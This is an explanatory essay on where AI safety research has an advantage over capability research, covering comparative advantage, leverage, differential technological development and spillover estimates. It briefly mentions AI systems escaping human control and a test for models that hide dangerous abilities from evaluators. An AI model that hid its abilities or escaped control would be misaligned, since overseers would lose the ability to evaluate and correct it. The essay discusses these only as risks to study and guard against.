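# Where AI safety research has an advantage over capability research

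## What it means for safety research to have an advantage

AI safety research is technical work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. AI capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Both fields draw on the same machine-learning researchers and specialised chips, often on the same budgets, and increasingly on the labour of AI systems. A company, government or charitable funder with a little more of these resources therefore has to choose between the fields. Safety research has an advantage where the extra resources would do more good in safety research than in capability research. This may be true of only some kinds of safety work.

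### Telling the two fields apart

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguished its capability research from its safety research in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023). The company classes work as capability research if that work makes AI systems better at all sorts of tasks. Examples include making large language models more efficient and improving the algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Its safety projects include mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can understand, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find where it fails.

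Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is harder to classify. People rate a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. This can make a model more honest and less harmful, but it also makes the model a much better product, so people in the field have long argued over whether RLHF was ever safety research. Anthropic maintains that it was, partly because later safety techniques grew out of it, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles. This is a good reason to think that RLHF helped safety research, but it leaves open how much RLHF also sped up the arrival of more powerful systems. Defining safety research by its purpose cannot settle that question, because the same work can lower one risk and raise another.

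*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) draws a similar line. It lists research priorities from an April 2025 conference in Singapore that had more than a hundred participants from eleven countries. It limits technical safety research to work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", which allows for work that does both. It divides the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release through monitoring and intervention, and it excludes research on AI policy.

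### Absolute and comparative advantage

Suppose a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable models, can produce either 10 units of capability progress or 5 units of safety progress in a year, and a university group can produce either 1 unit of capability progress or 2 units of safety progress.

| | Capability, if it does nothing else | Safety, if it does nothing else | What one unit of safety costs it |
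|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 10 | 5 | 2 units of capability |
| University group | 1 | 2 | half a unit of capability |

The lab has an absolute advantage in both fields because it produces more in each. Whoever gives up the least other work to do a task has a comparative advantage in it. In safety research, that is the university group, even though the lab is two and a half times as productive in that field.

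The difference affects how the two should spend their time. If each splits its year evenly between capability and safety, together they produce 5.5 units of capability and 3.5 of safety. If the university group instead works only on safety, and the lab spends 55% of its year on capability and the rest on safety, total capability is still 5.5 units but total safety rises to 4.25, although neither has become better at its work. David Ricardo used this reasoning in 1817 to explain why two countries gain from trade even when one of them makes everything more efficiently.

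In a 2016 talk on how to do the most good, the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt applied comparative advantage to individuals, organisations and time. Someone who would be a mediocre technical researcher but communicates well may do more good by helping researchers explain their work. People alive today have a comparative advantage in problems that will arrive soon, because people who come later will have no chance to work on them.

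But the arithmetic applies only if the capability the lab gives up was worth having. A funder who thinks faster capability progress does harm would not count those 10 units as a loss, and would want the lab's 5 units of safety too. The university's figure of 2 also averages over very different kinds of research. Anthropic argues that some safety methods work only on large models. A group without access to such models might produce nothing on those methods and still do well on theory.

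### Leverage

Comparative advantage helps decide who should do which work, but not whether the next million dollars should go to safety research at all. That decision requires an estimate of leverage, which is the reduction in risk from one more unit of money, labour or computing power.

The usual way to estimate it comes from philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky developed a framework around 2013 for comparing causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness, and Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given amount of extra effort solves, and neglectedness is how few resources the problem receives compared with its size. With risk reduction as the good in question, the three multiply as follows:

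leverage = (risk removed ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ one extra unit)

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the risk removed per extra unit of effort. Suppose two problems pose equal risk, and a 1% increase in effort on either one solves a further 0.1% of that problem. The first has 100 researchers and the second has 10,000. One more researcher raises effort by 1% on the first problem but by only 0.01% on the second, and so solves a hundred times as much of the first.

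That result depends on diminishing returns. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, set out the simplest case, in which progress X grows with the logarithm of the work W already done, so that X = a log W. The next unit of work then adds a/W, which shrinks as the field fills up. If returns are linear instead, the thousandth researcher adds as much as the first, and neglect is no reason to join. (MacAskill and colleagues use "leverage" in a narrower sense, for the progress that work makes at the current margin compared with the average over the whole problem.)

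*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that diminishing returns are the norm and are probably close to logarithmic. It warns that neglect is a good sign only if others have neglected the problem for bad reasons. Ageing, for instance, accounts for a large share of the world's ill health, yet few institutes work on its causes, partly because many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about. Narrow problems also tend to score higher than broad ones, because defining a problem narrowly lets people pick out its most promising part. Comparing one well-chosen area of safety research with all of capability research would favour safety for this reason alone.

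All of this concerns the next unit of effort. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes that from how much the world should devote to a problem in total, which can have a different answer. For example, he says the first book on superintelligence was a bigger deal than the 101st would be.

### Four tests for a piece of safety research

The formula gives the leverage of a whole problem. A particular line of safety research can have far less leverage, or more, and most of the difference depends on whether extra effort produces more progress there, whether the work does little to advance capabilities, whether AI can speed it up in time, and whether developers will use the results.

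The value of extra effort depends on how important, tractable and neglected the specific line of work is. Safety research as a whole may be short of people even if one fashionable topic within it has plenty.

Leakage, or capability spillover, is progress in capability that safety research causes without aiming at it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposed that researchers measure it by applying a new safety method and checking whether scores that track general ability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet, also rise. *Safetywashing* (2024) recommends that people who design safety benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, report how closely benchmark scores follow the models' general capability. Where the two rise together, a developer can train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. These checks catch methods that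 directly make a model more capable, but they would miss a slower route, in which a safer product earns money that pays for the next, more powerful model.

Whether AI can speed up a line of research in time depends on how well people can check its output. Some research tasks have a clear test of success. On others, called fuzzy tasks, human judgement is unreliable, and an AI system may produce a lot of plausible work that nobody can confidently call good.

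Finally, a technique that no developer adopts reduces no risk. Adoption depends largely on the safety tax, the extra cost, delay or loss of performance in building a safe system instead of an unsafe one. But competition need not prevent adoption. *The Singapore Consensus* compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on information and standards for aviation safety, and it says rival AI developers would benefit from sharing some risk evaluations and risk-management standards.

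Work that does well on one test can do badly on another. RLHF does very well on adoption because developers had commercial reasons to want it, and it does badly on leakage for the same reason. A piece of pure theory might leak nothing but never reach a working system. Failing on leakage can be worse than failing on adoption, because unused work is worth roughly nothing, however good it is, while leakage subtracts from the work's value and in a bad case could make it negative.

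### Why the two speeds have no common unit

The units of capability and safety in the example of the lab and the university are made up, but this doesn't affect which of them has the comparative advantage in safety. If we made the unit of safety ten times as large, both would have to give up ten times as much capability to produce one unit, and the university would still give up less than the lab. However, a claim that safety research is moving "as fast as" capability research, or half as fast, depends on the units chosen.

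There is also no objective way to convert between measures of progress in safety research and capability research. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note that a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team wrote for colleagues, makes this point about alignment, the part of safety research that tries to give AI systems the intended goals and behaviour. It adds that one field may need more research than the other, and that what matters is whether researchers have solved alignment for a given level of capability by the time that level arrives.

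The same condition applies to safeguards in general. Adequate safeguards for each level of capability need to exist by the time that level arrives. Suppose that a dangerous level is 24 months away and its safeguards would take 30 months, which would make them 6 months late. If AI assistance doubles the speed of safety research only, the safeguards are ready in 15 months, 9 months early. But if it also triples the speed of capability research, the dangerous level arrives in 8 months and the safeguards are 7 months late. The delay is then a month longer than it would have been without AI assistance, even though safety research is twice as fast.

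On this view, the value of extra safety work is uneven. In the original case, cutting the safeguards' development time from 30 months to 25 would still leave them a month late, but a slightly larger cut would have them ready in time. The note suggests that success may be all-or-nothing in this way if AI systems improve very quickly. That is probably too strict if progress is slower, because partial safeguards can make a disaster less likely or less severe, and each improvement therefore has some value.

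Delaying capability by 6 months would also have closed the original gap. Accordingly, Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats safety progress as one of three factors. The other two are risk evaluation, which is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development is, and capability restraint, which is the ability to steer or hold back development of more powerful AI when safety requires it.

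### The dispute in late 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic credited Claude with leading about a quarter of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but conceded in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a warning that capability may accelerate beyond human ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

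People who accept that danger still disagree about where additional effort should go. Some would develop safety first, following the principle of differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. Others, including Anthropic, favour doing safety research on the most advanced models and accept that this will also advance capability somewhat. A more sceptical group warns that safety research can raise risk, for example by making a dangerous system easier to sell. Others would put slowing capability first. *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) compares that option with alignment research as a use of money and effort.

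## The case for developing safety ahead of capability

The case for developing safety first starts from the claim that people can rarely stop a useful technology from arriving, but can often change what arrives before it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this claim in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity could die out or permanently lose its potential.

### Bostrom's principle

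Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Someone will evade any ban, because the world has many independent powers, surveillance is limited, and some technologies need neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal with tiny self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere.

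Governments and funders have some influence over how fast each technology develops, and possibly over the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed that they try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. He named this approach differential technological development. In biotechnology, it would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

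He applied the principle to AI in almost the opposite way from safety researchers today. He listed superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds, among the technologies to speed up. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that superintelligence could reduce other risks, for instance by shortening the wait between dangerous nanotechnology and the defences against it. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, so he thought superintelligence should come first.

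Bostrom returned to the argument in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which *Differential technological development*, a 2020 summary on the EA Forum, quotes at length. There he named its premise the technological completion conjecture, which is that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Scientists often use a version of this idea to oppose funding cuts, arguing that a cut achieves nothing because somebody elsewhere will do the work. Bostrom pointed out that they almost never use it to oppose funding increases, where it applies equally well. He answered that even if a technology is certain to arrive, its timing, who develops it and in what circumstances can matter a great deal.

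History suggests that technologies could often have arrived at different times. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development* (2024), gives the example of Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator. Babbage designed it in the 1820s, and the workshops of his day could probably have made it, but engineers did not finish most of it until 1991. Sandberg also sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas.

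The case for developing safety first requires only that dangerous AI capabilities will probably arrive within the period that today's research can influence. This is a weaker claim than the full conjecture, which is about the very long run. If safeguards will also arrive eventually, most of the value of safety research lies in getting them sooner.

### From technologies to ideas

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the principle from technologies to knowledge. They defined differential intellectual progress as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress", according to the *Differential intellectual progress* entry on the forum LessWrong. For AI, they wanted work on the philosophical, scientific and technical problems of safety to outpace work on capability, so that the first superhuman systems would be safe. An unsafe superhuman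 system requires only capability research, but a safe one requires safety research as well.

This wider version includes work that has little to do with machine learning. Tomasik's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2015) argued for advancing social science, philosophy and institutions for international cooperation ahead of most technology. He warned that this could backfire if only some people became more reflective, because they might lose the race to those who did not stop to think. He also guessed that direct work on the philosophy and strategy of AI did more good per dollar than encouraging reflection in general, although not vastly more. Bostrom's later writings define technology broadly enough to include institutional designs and ideas, as the EA Forum's *Differential progress* entry notes, so the two principles have largely merged.

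### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the principle into advice for research funders, regulators and companies. Earlier work on responsible innovation had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time, whereas this paper examined how technologies affect one another's risks. It distinguished three kinds of technology that can make a dangerous one less harmful.

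Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, gives the example of carbon capture, which reduces the emissions of a fossil-fuel power plant. Defensive technologies protect people from the dangerous technology without changing it. A vaccine against an engineered virus fits this definition better than Sandberg's example of seat belts and airbags, which carmakers build into the car. Substitute technologies provide the same benefits with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

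Alignment research produces safety technology in this sense, because it changes the AI system. A program that repairs software before an AI-assisted attacker can break in is defensive. A safety technology works only if the people who control the dangerous system install it properly, while a defensive one can protect people from a developer who ignores safety. As an example of poor installation, Sandberg describes permissive action links, the coded locks that the United States added to its nuclear weapons from the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. The locks were mandatory, but the armed forces resented them, took many years to fit them properly, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

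Sandbrink and colleagues argued that the approach can be used only if someone can foresee or identify what a technology will do, and someone can change when it arrives relative to other technologies. They found that both conditions can sometimes be met. The first version of *Differential technology development* called the approach a principle, while a more cautious revision in December 2023 called it one lens for generating options, which policymakers should then consider more broadly. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renamed the approach but kept both conditions.

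### What a year is worth

Suppose a dangerous AI capability will arrive in year 6 and its safeguard in year 9, and that each year between them carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in all three years is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94.1%, which leaves a risk of about 5.9%. The table shows the risk with different arrival dates.

| Change | Capability arrives | Safeguard arrives | Years exposed | Risk of catastrophe |
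|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 6 | Year 9 | 3 | 5.9% |
| Safeguard a year sooner | Year 6 | Year 8 | 2 | 4.0% |
| Capability a year later | Year 7 | Year 9 | 2 | 4.0% |
| Both 20% faster | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 2.5 | 4.9% |
| Only capability 20% faster | Year 5 | Year 9 | 4 | 7.8% |

Bringing the safeguard forward by a year is worth the same as delaying the capability by a year. Speeding up all research also shortens the gap, but inefficiently. Safety research would need to go 12.5% faster to deliver the safeguard in year 8, whereas all research would need to go 50% faster to shorten the gap by the same amount.

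The benefit of general progress also depends on danger building up with time. Suppose instead that each new generation of AI systems carries a 2% risk and developers release one generation a year. If all research goes 20% faster, a new generation arrives every ten months, but three still arrive before the safeguard is ready, so the total risk is still 5.9%. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks, which grow with the time people spend in a dangerous situation, from step risks, which come from moving into a new one. AI probably poses both. Criminals have more opportunities to misuse a model the longer it is available, whereas the danger of a system escaping human control comes mainly with each new system. The larger the share of step risk, the weaker the case for speeding up all research.

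These figures hold only if the safeguard works completely, everyone adopts it at once, and safety research has no effect on capability. If the work that brings the safeguard forward by a year also brings the capability forward by six months, the gap shrinks only to two and a half years, and about half of the benefit is lost.

### Defensive accelerationism and cyber defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a version of the principle called defensive accelerationism (def/acc or d/acc). It calls for faster progress on technologies that favour defenders over attackers, preferably ones that do not give a central authority more power. Bostrom, by contrast, had included surveillance among the technologies to pursue vigorously, because it would make regulations easier to enforce. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) expects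 surveillance to increase risk by default, because so many people regard it as a tool of tyranny.

Cyber defence is one area where the order in which safety and capability arrive already matters. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of *The Singapore Consensus*, reported that new AI models had abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities that people find in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Such a discovery makes software safer if maintainers write a fix and users install it before attackers exploit the flaw, but it does harm if attackers act first, so finding flaws faster is not enough. Bengio and colleagues list faster repair of critical infrastructure and tools that favour defenders among their research priorities, so this work was still unfinished as of July 2026.

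They also estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. If a developer gives defenders early access to a new closed model, the defenders have roughly that long to find and fix flaws before attackers can run something comparable on their own computers, where no company can monitor them or cut them off. This is the same gap as in the table, but here the defence can come first. The head start is short for a hospital or power company that updates its software once a year.

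The 2026 edition also added societal resilience to the first edition's three areas of safety research. Bengio and colleagues say the growing number of incidents shows that preventing harm at the source is not enough. Their priorities for resilience include better screening of commercial DNA orders, to give defenders the advantage in biology.

A commenter on *ASI existential risk reconsidering alignment as a goal* objects that imperfect defences of this kind "only buy time", whereas an aligned superintelligence could provide a lasting solution. This is fair criticism of relying on defensive technologies alone, since well-patched software would probably not contain a superintelligence with bad goals. But the extra time is valuable if people use it to finish developing the lasting solution, and defences against hackers and engineered viruses would be useful even if alignment were easy.

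### Whether anyone can predict the effects

Funders can put safety first only if they can tell which technologies are safe, and the record of such predictions is poor. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they allowed him to publish it. American engineers translated it and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

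Nielsen's objection is deeper, because it applies even when people understand a technology well. A missile shield may make a country more willing to strike first, because the country no longer fears retaliation, even though the shield looks purely defensive. A brain-computer interface might help people keep up with advanced AI, or it might give companies and governments a way to control people. Bostrom gave some forms of geoengineering as an example of technology not to develop, while other people see geoengineering as a remedy for climate change. Nielsen found that well-informed people often think it is obvious whether a technology reduces risk, but disagree about the answer. In 2002, Bostrom counted work on superintelligence as risk-reducing. Nielsen suspects that few people today would agree, and he wonders whether such judgements simply follow whichever danger people are discussing most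 at the time.

Sandberg replies that prediction is easier when the risk comes from a defining feature of the technology, as with nuclear weapons, whose destructive power physicists could foresee from the energy in nuclear reactions. It is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Cryptographers, for example, know that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break nearly all current encryption, and are already preparing replacements. Sandberg adds that people who disagree about a technology's consequences often agree more about what would make it safer, though not always, as the missile shield shows.

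AI is a hard case by these standards. Sandberg himself warns that the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are many and mixed. Nobody can foresee everything a more capable model will do. It is much easier to judge a specific safeguard for an existing system, such as a test for whether a model hides dangerous abilities from its evaluators. Nielsen accepts that the answer is often reasonably clear for current technologies, and recommends that funders regularly re-examine their judgements about newer ones and seek independent opinions. The objection is therefore strong against classifying whole fields as safe or dangerous decades in advance, but much weaker against most current safety research.

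Waiting for better information about a technology can make it harder to control. The historian David Collingridge observed that the conditions for understanding a technology and for controlling it tend to conflict. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, calls this the basic challenge of risk control. Early on, a technology is easy to change but hard to understand, and by the time people understand it, too many of them depend on it for it to be changed easily. Sandbrink and colleagues argued in 2022 that changing the order in which technologies are developed can still help late in the spread of a harmful one. For instance, people can still develop a defence after it is too late to prevent the threat.

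### Whether anyone can change the timing

Companies and countries competing over AI have strong reasons to keep developing it whatever others do. Sandberg's history of attempts to restrict technologies gives some support to this objection. In the 1990s, the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls and largely failed, because code is easy to copy. When Congress stopped federal funding for most research on embryonic stem cells, private donors and state governments paid for it instead. Restrictions worked better, though never completely, where few people wanted the technology, as with human reproductive cloning, or where the technology needed large, visible facilities, as with nuclear weapons. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Thinking Out Loud*, Sandbrink and colleagues concede that delaying a technology may be difficult unless one or a few coordinating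 actors lead its development.

But slowing a technology down requires much more agreement than speeding one up. Suppose 20 laboratories could each develop something harmful, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas called this problem the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic favours useful research. If 20 funders each have only a 5% chance of recognising a good safety project, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fund it.

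Sustained funding can bring a safer technology forward, as it did with solar power. Governments and companies supported solar when it was far too expensive to compete, and the price of a solar module has tended to fall by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by almost nine-tenths. Sandberg considers solar power a better model than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, both of which took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

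The comparison with solar panels makes AI safety look somewhat more promising than it is, because people buy cheap panels to save money, whereas a safeguard that makes an AI system slower or less useful has no such appeal. One funder can pay to develop a safeguard, but many competing developers may have to adopt it, which would again require agreement. Sandberg also expects opposition to the approach wherever one side's gain is another's loss, as it is when a lab divides a fixed supply of chips between safety and capability.

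Nielsen thinks that Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans. He writes that the locks on a house will not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. Public opposition has probably prevented or considerably delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without an outright ban, by making them too costly to develop. Even a partial delay can matter a lot, since a year's delay has the same value in the table as a year's head start for the safeguard.

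### Whether faster progress in general would do as well

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2014 essay that technological and economic progress has only a modest effect on long-term welfare, although it has historically made people richer and better able to cope with problems. If someone had replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, people would have enjoyed the nineteenth century a lot more, but in the long run the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. This weakens the case for a funder to support all progress. Changing the order in which technologies arrive can alter what happens, and could decide whether humanity has a long future.

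Tomasik asks whether faster technological progress would bring equally fast progress in wisdom. He argues that if people in the Middle Ages had quickly developed technology to the verge of general AI, their institutions would have improved too, but they would have missed centuries of political and moral learning. He also offers the counterarguments that growth may make countries more cooperative, because there is more to share, and that waiting is risky if another cold war would leave the world less able to handle AI.

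The best argument for speed, which Bostrom made in 2002, is that safe superintelligence could reduce other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. Sandberg describes this as a reason for a "cautious but speedy approach to AI", though he notes that safety researchers still debate whether it is correct. Suppose, with the same arrival dates, that these other dangers carry their own yearly risk, which ends once AI is both powerful and safe. Making everything 20% faster ends that risk in year 7.5, half a year earlier than bringing only the safeguard forward to year 8, but it also exposes people to unsafe AI for half a year longer. It is therefore better only if the other dangers together pose a risk above 2% a year, the risk from the unsafe AI. Even then, it would require faster progress across all research, while bringing the safeguard forward requires only somewhat faster progress in one small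 field.

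## The case for accepting spillovers and building the AI skills that safety needs

Some safety researchers think that safety work brings dangerous capabilities forward by days rather than months, so they recommend choosing the most useful safety work and worrying little about its effect on capabilities. Others go further and deliberately make AI systems better at skills that safety research needs, such as philosophical reasoning.

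### A rough estimate of accidental spillover

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, safety researchers debated online whether their field had sped up the arrival of dangerous AI. One of them, who had done early work on training models with human feedback, roughly estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%.

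Adding 10% more capability researchers would probably speed up AI progress by only about 3%, because they would crowd into the same problems and because progress depends so much on computing power. Safety researchers have other aims, so they should speed it up less. If the same number of safety researchers each contributed a tenth as much, progress would be 0.3% faster. Even at the full 1%, a system otherwise five years away would arrive only about 18 days sooner.

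### Weighing faster capability against faster safety

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI company Conjecture, called it "obviously bad" to speed up public progress towards artificial general intelligence if there is more than a 10% chance that an unaligned system will cause a catastrophe. Conjecture accepted that this might sometimes be necessary, but wanted much stronger evidence than people usually ask for. The same researcher replied that the argument should be quantified, and proposed doing so by multiplying three numbers.

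A is the share of AI researchers who work on existential safety, which tries to prevent AI from destroying humanity or its future. The researcher put it at 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the work. B is how much safety researchers who ignore spillover speed up capability, as a fraction of how much they would speed it up by working on it directly. The researcher guessed 10%. C is the harm from a month of faster capability progress divided by the benefit from a month of faster safety research, which the researcher guessed was 10.

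Suppose that safety researchers make up 10% of all AI researchers and together produce a month of progress on safety. If they had worked on capability, they would have advanced it by a tenth of a month. Their safety work accidentally advances capability by a tenth of that, or about seven hours. Since a day of capability progress does ten times as much harm as a day of safety progress does good, those seven hours cancel out about three days of the safety progress. The harm is A × B × C, or 10% of the benefit. If safety researchers are only 1% of the total, the harm is 1% of the benefit.

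C is higher than the earlier table of arrival dates implies. In that table, a year's delay to capability was worth the same as a year's head start for a safeguard, but a delay also gives people more time for everything else that could reduce the risk, such as writing laws. If technical safety research is a tenth of all useful preparation, a month's delay is worth about ten months of safety research. The researcher thought C had been much lower in the past, when few people were preparing for advanced AI, and expected it to rise as more of the world responded.

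The estimated harm from spillover shrinks further because capability research probably accounts for less than 30% of what brings powerful AI closer. The rest comes from things like better computing hardware, experience with products and a growing supply of skilled people. After such corrections, the researcher estimated that spillover cancels about 1% of the value of safety work.

The table shows how far the three numbers would have to move to change the conclusion.

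| Safety researchers as a share of the total (A) | Relative spillover (B) | Relative harm of faster capability (C) | Cost as a share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| 1% | 1,000% | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 1,000% | 10 | 1,000% |

Changing A alone cannot make safety research harmful. With B at 10% and C at 10, the harm would equal the benefit only if every AI researcher worked on safety. When the field is small, each person's work can also have more spillover and still do more good than harm, because each researcher adds a larger share of all progress on safety.

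Most of the disagreement is about B. The researcher thought many people in AI safety would put it near 100%, and at 1,000% for good alignment work. A value of 1,000% would mean that someone trying to align AI advances capability ten times as much as someone trying to advance capability. The researcher would consider spillover worth thinking about at 100% and a major factor in choosing projects at 1,000%.

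The same numbers can help compare two projects. Suppose one produces 1 unit of safety progress and no capability, while another produces 10 units of safety progress and 1 unit of capability, and a unit of either takes about the same labour. The second project is better unless a unit of capability does more than nine times as much harm as a unit of safety does good. The estimates above put the ratio of that harm to that good, A × C, between 0.1 and 1, because a unit of labour advances a large field less than it advances a small one.

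Avoiding spillover also has a downside. If safety researchers avoided 30% of their possible topics, they would crowd into the rest and get diminishing returns. The researcher guessed that this would be at least two to four times as bad as scaling down work on every topic equally.

### Where the estimates are weakest

B is an average, and a few projects could account for most of the spillover. One participant in the debate argued that some of the most valuable ideas in AI come from people concerned about safety, and gave human feedback as an example. The researcher replied that clever ideas have mattered less than spending on larger models. The researcher added that, to the extent safety-minded people had sped up AI, they had done so mainly through OpenAI's training of GPT-3, which some had worked on because they expected a big advance in capability.

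This reply supports ignoring accidental spillover, but it doesn't justify building more powerful models to study them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments for doing that didn't persuade the researcher. Much of the safety work that needs a larger model can wait until the model exists anyway, whereas avoiding every topic with some spillover would leave important work undone indefinitely.

ChatGPT is a harder case. Another participant blamed an OpenAI alignment team for its early arrival, because the team had developed InstructGPT, a model trained with human feedback to follow instructions better. ChatGPT then pushed Google to compete harder and drew billions of dollars into AI. The researcher blamed the free public release instead. Anthropic had trained a very similar chat model long before and used it for research without attracting much attention. The distinction is fair, but safety researchers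 inside a company often have little control over what it releases. If they can predict that their work will lead to a product, the product's effect belongs in their estimate of B.

The other participant agreed that the balance between safety and capability is what matters in principle, but wanted researchers to aim for minimal spillover in practice. People who enjoy a project, or whose employer profits from it, may persuade themselves that its spillover is small. This is a good reason to measure B instead of relying on their judgement, but a weaker reason to avoid every project with some spillover, because even a fairly large error in B leaves most of the benefit intact. For example, if B were 30% instead of 10%, the loss in the second row of the table would rise only from 10% to 30%.

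### Training the skills that companies neglect

Making a model more capable on purpose needs a separate defence, because the calculation covers only capability gains that are by-products. The main example is work on conceptual reasoning, the philosophy-like reasoning people need for problems they cannot settle by experiment or proof. A team at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, is trying to make AI systems better at it.

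Emery Cooper, a member of the team, argues that once models can do risk-reducing work as well as human experts, they may produce far more of it than people working without AI. A lot then depends on how early AI can do this work relative to when it acquires dangerous capabilities. Ordinary training may not produce these skills in time, because it needs plentiful data and reliable feedback, which are lacking for fuzzy tasks such as working out how to govern systems more capable than any human. People may also have to get some of the decisions involved right the first time.

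The team has therefore worked with Anthropic to build tests of conceptual reasoning. One measures how well models judge informal arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. According to the research group Epoch AI, it contains 560 texts that each defend a position and 1,461 arguments against them, with 2,140 ratings by experts. Experts often disagree about which position is right, but they can judge the quality of an argument. Another test has 537 multiple-choice questions about decisions that reveal how similar agents will behave, such as an AI system's choices when dealing with copies of itself. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, and the rest measure a model's attitudes. Anthropic says that the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions and Cooper checked them all.

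The team also wants to build tools. In an update on the funding platform Manifund, it said its immediate goal was an AI that can write good critiques of conceptual arguments.

The argument for this work is that AI companies already try very hard to make models better at coding, mathematics and AI research, so a few outsiders can add almost nothing to those skills but much more to a skill the companies neglect. Suppose that 5,000 people are working on AI systems' ability to do AI research and 20 are working on conceptual reasoning. Ten more people on conceptual reasoning would increase the effort there by 50%. Even if half of their work carried over to AI research, it would be equivalent to adding five people to 5,000, an increase of 0.1%.

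Conjecture had already rejected a version of this argument, that pushing capabilities matters little if others would do the same work anyway. In *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, Cameron D. (2026) questions the common assumption that capability researchers have already thought of anything a safety researcher might say. Some questions are so complex, and connect to so many others, that even a large group of experts may have missed a useful approach. The 0.1% figure is based on the assumption that outsiders produce ordinary work, so it would be far too low if one of them found a method that the 5,000 had overlooked.

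### Shared bottlenecks

In 2026, a critic on the forum LessWrong argued that deliberately building such skills is a bad bet. The critic was responding to a group of related proposals, including the Redwood project. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, for instance, had suggested improving the skills that alignment research needs without advancing general capability too much, because handing safety research over to AI is safer while AI systems are less capable. A member of the team that built the decision-theory test replied to the critic at length.

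The critic first argues that the same weaknesses hold AI back in safety research and in AI research generally. Models are poor at messy conceptual reasoning and at judging what to believe, and they are unreliable when there is no correct answer to check against. If researchers fix any of these problems, AI will probably also get better at inventing training methods and designing new kinds of model. Powerful AI would then arrive sooner, leaving less time for work that AI assistance cannot speed up much. For example, access to models six months ahead of today's would help AI companies a lot but do little for people trying to get a bill through Congress.

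Narrow improvements have spread to other areas before. Training on logic problems has improved models' results on unrelated mathematics tests. Asking a model to think step by step began as a simple way to get better answers and helped lead to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. Even if a method improved only philosophical reasoning, a company might copy it for other uses.

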